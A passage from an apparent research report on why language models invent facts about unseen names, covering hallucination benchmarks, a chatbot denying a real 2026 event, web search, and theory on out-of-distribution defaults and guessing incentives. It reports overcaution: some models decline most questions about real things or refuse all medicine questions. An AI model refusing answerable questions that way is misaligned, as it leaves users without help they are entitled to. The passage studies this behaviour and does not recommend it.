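Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer than half of the invented names as real, but it also declined five out of six questions about real things. Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the newer one, Llama 3.3, declined far fewer questions about real things and got more of them right, but it also treated many more invented species and medicines as real.

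Caution does not explain all the differences between models. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B declined questions about real things at similar rates, yet Claude accepted five times as many invented species and medicines. Some of Claude's answers in this test included hedges. One described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering species from Mexico, then added that this was all Claude could confidently provide.

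The type of name also made a large difference. GPT-4o accepted 22 percent of the invented medicines but 91 percent of the invented bacteria. The Gemma 2 models accepted none of the invented medicines, but only because they declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

Qwen 2.5 7B invented a meaning for 11 percent of the names in PhantomBench but accepted 64 percent of the species and medicines in *HalluLens* as real. The questions in *HalluLens* state what kind of thing the name refers to, as in "I want to know more about animal *Penapis lusitanica*", and a Latin species name looks much the same whether it is real or not. The two benchmarks also judge answers differently. A single figure for how often a model invents things therefore means little unless the reader knows which names and questions were used.

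### Invented things as a substitute for rare ones

Errors about rare real things are hard to measure because someone has to know the right answers. Jung and Gonen propose testing models on invented names instead. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, a model's abstention rate on invented things correlated at 0.755 with its rate on rare real things, but only at 0.322 with its rate on common ones.

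Models also worded their abstentions similarly for invented and rare things. For common things, they more often accepted that the thing existed but declined to give the requested detail, for example because a general concept has no place of origin.

The comparison covers only whether a model abstained, not whether its answers were right. Invented names can help predict when a model will attempt an answer about something rare, but not how often that answer will be false, because a description of a rare disease may be correct while any specific description of an invented one is wrong. A high correlation also does not mean the two abstention rates are equal.

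### Invented bacteria and borrowed traits

Biologists give every species a two-part Latin name in a fixed format, which makes a false one easy to mistake for a real one. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, tested 57 models on 200 invented names for bacteria, with 50 of each of these kinds:

- two English words, such as *Amber Field*
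- two invented Latin words, such as *Solispira lumina*
- a real genus with an invented species, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*
- an invented genus with a real species word, such as *Temporibacter coli*

The researchers asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species was not real or the model had no information. Any rating other than "NA" counted as an error. Because the models were not asked for descriptions, the test measures false claims of knowledge rather than invented traits.

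The models made this error in 33.6 percent of all answers. The rate was 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano, 2.5 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for Grok 4, but 92 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. These rates include mild errors, in which a model claimed only limited knowledge. According to the project's web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the leading models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5 percent of answers, and the weakest in about 65 percent.

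The prompt made the task easier by offering "NA" as an answer, which an ordinary user's question would not do. Both versions of the prompt allowed "NA", but Llama 3 8B's error rate fell from 97.5 to 74 percent when the prompt also explained what each level of knowledge meant.

GPT-5 nano's near-perfect score may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "NA", because it also gave that answer for about twice as many real species as most other models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 date from 2025, and none of the three tests includes a model released in 2026, so rates for current assistants could be quite different.

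The study's results on real bacteria tell us more about borrowed traits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified all eight species that require a high level of laboratory containment. But it also assigned that level to *Brucella cytisi* and *Brucella grignonensis*, which belong in the lowest category. Other members of the genus *Brucella* are dangerous, and *Brucella cytisi* had only recently been moved into the genus from another one. The model seems to have given both species the containment level typical of the genus. It might do the same with an invented *Brucella* species, though the researchers did not test this.

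Münch and colleagues also found that models were more accurate on real species when they rated their knowledge of them as extensive, though they still made many errors. Accuracy averaged 79.7 percent for species with a rating of extensive knowledge and 72.6 percent for those with a rating of limited knowledge.

### Denying something real

A model can also make the opposite error and deny that a real thing exists or that a real event happened. On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from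 misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

The denial treats the absence of a record as evidence that nothing happened. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether the model would have a record of the event if it were real:

P(real | no record) = r·m / (r·m + 1 − r)

Here r is the probability that the event is real, before considering whether the model has a record of it, and m is the probability that the model has no record of a real event of this kind. The formula assumes that a model never has a record of an invented event.

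Suppose r is 0.9. If a president was captured well before a model's training data ended, the model would almost certainly have a record of it, so m might be 0.01. Without a record, the probability that the capture happened falls to about 0.08, which is good reason to doubt it. For an event after the training data ended, m is 1 and the probability stays at 0.9. The lack of a record is then no evidence about whether the event happened, and the model should answer that it can't tell.

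The denial was also more than an outdated answer. Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if it was true according to the training data, such as naming Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics when the data end in 2023. By that standard, saying that Maduro was president would merely be out of date, but data from 2024 could not support the claim that nobody had captured him in 2026.

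This is a single news event, so it gives no indication of how often models make such denials.

### What web search changes

Two days after the capture, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so Columbia Journalism Review attributes the earlier failure to ChatGPT not searching the web.

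Most chatbots with web search do not use it for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automatic system decides when to search, and the companies do not disclose how it works. This system can misjudge a question. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud", so the question received fewer computing resources and may have been answered from old data.

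Search can also help with invented names. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often led ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to abstain, probably because it found no matching pages, but they did not measure this effect. The invented names they used are an easy case for a search engine, since they kept only names that were missing from a huge collection of text.

Rare things that do exist are harder to handle with web search. A search may return a few pages about an uncommon disease, and the model may still describe it wrongly. In languages with less material online, a search may find nothing about a real thing, which could lead the model to decline when it should answer. Privacy or safety rules prevent some organisations, particularly in health care and national security, from letting a model search the web at all.

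Search also does not remove a model's tendency to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses this tendency in models with and without search. A search for Velk might return pages about a person or company with the same name. The model would then have to detect that these pages do not describe a programming language, and still decline to give a release year.

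## Does research on out-of-distribution generalisation explain these errors?

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied how trained systems handle unfamiliar inputs, mostly using *classifiers*, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. Some of their results help explain why resemblance misleads a model and why a model has a default answer. They are less useful for predicting which wrong answer a language model will give.

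### A limit on errors in a new domain

A spam filter trained on one group's email may work less well for a new user who receives different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly such a filter can do. For any rule h that answers yes or no,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The error on old data is the share of cases like the training examples that h gets wrong.

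The distance d measures how much the old and new inputs differ, regardless of the correct answers. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares across all pairs of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. In practice, researchers estimate it by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better this classifier does, the larger the estimate.

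The last term, λ, is the lowest value that any single rule can reach for the sum of its errors on the old and new data. If λ is large, no rule works well in both domains, and training on the old data cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the new data.

Because of this last term, a rule can fail on new data even when the new data closely resembles the old. Suppose a rule takes a short program with a claimed output and accepts or rejects the claim. The same programs and claims occur in Python and in Velk, but the correct verdict differs in 40 percent of cases because Velk counts list items from 1. If the input doesn't include the name of the language, the inputs are identical and d is 0. A perfect Python rule has an error of 0 on the old data. But any rule must give the same verdict in both languages, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the correct verdicts differ, and λ is 0.40.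 The limit is 0 + 0 + 0.40, and the Python rule does get exactly 40 percent of the Velk cases wrong.

Including the language's name in the rule's input does not solve the problem. λ can now fall to 0, because one rule can treat Python and Velk programs differently. But d can rise to 2, because two rules can agree on every Python program and disagree on every Velk program. The limit is then 100 percent, so it rules out no error rate. Python examples alone give no reason to prefer the correct rule for Velk over a wrong one.

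Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct answers to differ little between domains, so they focused on measuring how the inputs differ. This works for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but not for `scores[1]`, which can refer to different elements in different programming languages.

The theorem cannot predict a language model's error rate, such as how often GPT-5's Cangjie programs will fail to compile. It covers yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model writes text. It also assumes independent samples from both domains, and nobody can draw a representative sample of the questions that users will ask about a new language. Calculating λ requires the correct answers in the new domain. Even if all these conditions were met, the theorem would give only an upper limit, and the actual error could be far lower.

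Large models cause a further difficulty. When researchers estimate d from samples, they have to add a term for sampling error:

4 · √[(2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/c)) / m]

Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each domain, and c is the accepted risk that the limit fails. V is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex the available rules are. For example, if V were one billion, this term alone would stay above 1 until each sample contained about 900 billion inputs.

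### Drifting towards a constant guess

A limit on the number of errors gives no information about what the errors will be. Many researchers had assumed that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As inputs moved away from the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best guess that a network could make without seeing the input:

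f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer to example i, and L is the *loss*, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The prediction f must be the same for every example.

Suppose that a classifier learns to identify the language of a program from 100 examples, of which 50 are in Python, 30 in Java and 20 in Rust. The loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct language. These are the average losses for three constant predictions:

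| Python | Java | Rust | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

The best constant prediction matches the share of each label in the training data. If the pattern holds, the classifier's output should approach these shares as programs become less like those it was trained on, whatever the programs contain.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three kinds of loss. For example, they trained some networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object, and trained others on skin images from one country and tested them on images from another. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a classifier to tell it from the training data, much as in the estimate of d. The more easily this classifier separated the two sets, the closer the networks' predictions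 were to the constant guess.

The only text dataset was Amazon reviews by new customers. The researchers kept only reviews that had been classified wrongly, to enlarge the difference from the training data. This weakens the result for text, because a network's wrong predictions are often less confident than its correct ones and so may already be closer to the constant guess.

The researchers traced the drift to the way each layer of a network multiplies the incoming representation by its weights and adds constants called *biases*. In the later layers, unfamiliar images produced smaller products than familiar ones because their representations matched the weights less well, so the biases dominated the output. When the researchers calculated what the biases would produce without any signal from the image, the result was close to the constant guess.

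The researchers also found exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool a network led to predictions further from the constant guess, even though these images were less like the training data. The same happened when a network that estimated people's ages received photographs with speckled noise. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the network treated the unfamiliar noise as a familiar feature, which is closer to borrowing than to a constant guess.

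The constant guess can also be to abstain. In one experiment with ten classes of image, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Naming the same class every time would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so abstaining is the best constant choice. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training.

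### The default answer of a language model

A team with three of the same members then looked for a similar default in language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied *finetuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples require facts that the model never learned. It has no knowledge to connect the question with the answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The researchers call the result a "blind guess":

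P* = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples only

Here sᵢ is the answer or reward attached to example i. The formula resembles the one for the constant guess but leaves out all the familiar examples and the original training data.

The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

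The second experiment used trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the model before finetuning and counted the wrong ones. They then compared three sets of finetuning labels:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions, the model used that reply increasingly often on unfamiliar test questions and still answered most familiar ones correctly.
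- With the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the reply did not depend on whether it knew the answer.

The last two versions contained the same number of refusals, so the difference came from which examples were labelled with refusals. A developer has to find out what a particular model doesn't know before relabelling the examples. Meta's training of Llama 3 to decline questions may have worked the same way.

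Rewards had a similar effect. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options, a random guess earns an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3 points, but abstained when doing so earned 0.

Training a model this way is harder with long answers, because a person would have to rewrite each one to leave out only what the model doesn't know. Developers often use a second model to score the answers instead, but that model may also give high scores to claims it cannot check. Kang and colleagues trained a cautious scoring model on answers written by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's answers on subjects unfamiliar to it contained many errors and received low scores, so the scoring model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. The table shows the average share of claims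 that were true.

| Training method | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on written answers | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards from a standard scoring model | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards from a cautious scoring model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model finetuned on written answers described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with cautious rewards said only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films with puppets.

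The multiple-choice experiment is the best evidence of blind guessing, because the researchers specified exactly which guess to expect. In the trivia experiment, they counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, but did not examine the content of the wrong answers, which might have come from similar known facts. The study also used only one small model, finetuned for one task at a time. The researchers note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

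### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examine why models guess even before post-training. They build on a method by Alan Turing that uses the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a text collection occur only once, about 20 percent of further birthday facts would probably be missing from it.

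Their theorem turns this into a lower limit on errors. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs only once, not counting examples that answer "I don't know". E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true.

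According to the paper's summary, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong if 20 percent appear only once in its training data. The full formula gives a minimum close to 20 percent only when the training set is large. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 8 percent with one million examples and 18 percent with 100 million.

The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so any answer is equally likely to be correct. This assumption fits Velk's release year but not its order of arithmetic operations, which a model can infer correctly from other languages.

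An earlier version of the argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), needed a similar assumption. Its lower limit also depends on the share of facts missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, this limit becomes meaningless once the collection is large enough.

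Models can avoid these errors by abstaining, but they then match the training text less well. The theorem therefore applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Post-training can change their behaviour, and GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated afterwards.

According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess after post-training because the tests that developers use reward guessing. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing Velk's release year correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

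"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions. A correct answer would score 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, which does not follow from its formula). The guess about Velk would then score 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 points on average, so the model should abstain.

IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison of two OpenAI models on a test called SimpleQA. o4-mini looked better than a small version of GPT-5 on accuracy alone, but it seldom abstained and was wrong in three cases out of four. The small GPT-5 abstained more often and made fewer errors.

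### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that hallucination is mainly a product of badly designed tests and offer a "structural rebuttal". Their objection is reasonable against anyone who expects better scoring to solve the whole problem. But the theorem about facts seen once also explains the errors without reference to tests. Kalai and colleagues use incentives to explain why post-training fails to remove them.

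Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that models learn to guess by learning to predict text, because correct guesses are rewarded and wrong ones go unpunished. For example, the best guess for an unknown American surname is "Smith". The claim about punishment is inaccurate, since the training loss is high when a model gives the correct token a low probability. A model does best by spreading its probability over many surnames in the right proportions. But it still has to predict a surname, so the main argument, that learning to predict text teaches models to guess, still holds.

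Better scoring could also make models too cautious. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, told IBM that a model isn't very useful if it answers every question with "I don't know". Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, warned that penalising "I don't know" less during the first stage of training might have undesirable side effects.

Industry-wide incentives cannot explain why models differ so much. On PhantomBench, Gemma 3 12B invented meanings about six times as often as Llama 3.1 8B. Both developers had reason to care about the same popular benchmarks, so differences in post-training probably matter more.

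### A generic default or the nearest known thing?

These studies suggest that a model would answer questions about an unseen entity with a *generic default*, the reply that suits unfamiliar questions in general, whereas the research on borrowing suggests that it would give the answer for the nearest known entity.

The category formula from earlier in this report can produce both results. If the name and the prompt contain few clues, each category's weight stays close to how common it is, and the formula gives the most common answer overall. It gives a particular category's answer when the clues strongly favour that category.

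For Velk, both predictions are usually the same. Python and most other popular languages count from 0, so either way the model will answer 85. The predictions would differ for an invented language that looked like Lua, because Lua counts from 1.

*Latent Taxonomies* has the clearest evidence that models answer from the nearest known thing rather than from a generic default. Each extra property belonged to only one entity, so a generic default would have made all the properties about equally likely for that entity's partner. The models favoured the property of the most similar entity. The claims that models borrowed from particular existing drugs also suggest this, as do Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors about *Brucella*, which matched the genus rather than bacteria in general.

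The main evidence for a generic default is whether models answer at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless it recognises the name, while Qwen3-1.7B usually answers. Neither behaviour depends on which known thing the name resembles. The visible text in EsoLang-Bench's Whitespace programs also fits a default.

Cangjie is harder to classify. The model may have used Python forms in the failed programs by default, or because it found a resemblance to Python in the task rather than in the grammar. Without separate counts for each language, we cannot tell which from the results.

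The findings are easiest to reconcile if the two predictions apply to different parts of an answer. Post-training would set the default for whether the model answers, and the model would draw most of the content from similar things it knows. But the two parts may not be fully separate, since most of the wrong answers that began like refusals in Kazei's steering tests still gave an answer.

Recent work has mostly examined one part of the problem at a time. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Taxonomies* and the study of drug names examine which known things influence the content of an answer. None of them varies how similar an unseen entity is to known ones while keeping the generic default fixed.

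Researchers could do this by showing a model several versions of the Lua-like language, each less like Lua than the one before, and asking what `scores[1]` prints. If the model borrows from the nearest known language when the resemblance is strong and otherwise uses a default, it should switch from counting from 1 to counting from 0 as the resemblance fades. A model that had learned to decline unfamiliar questions should instead abstain more often.
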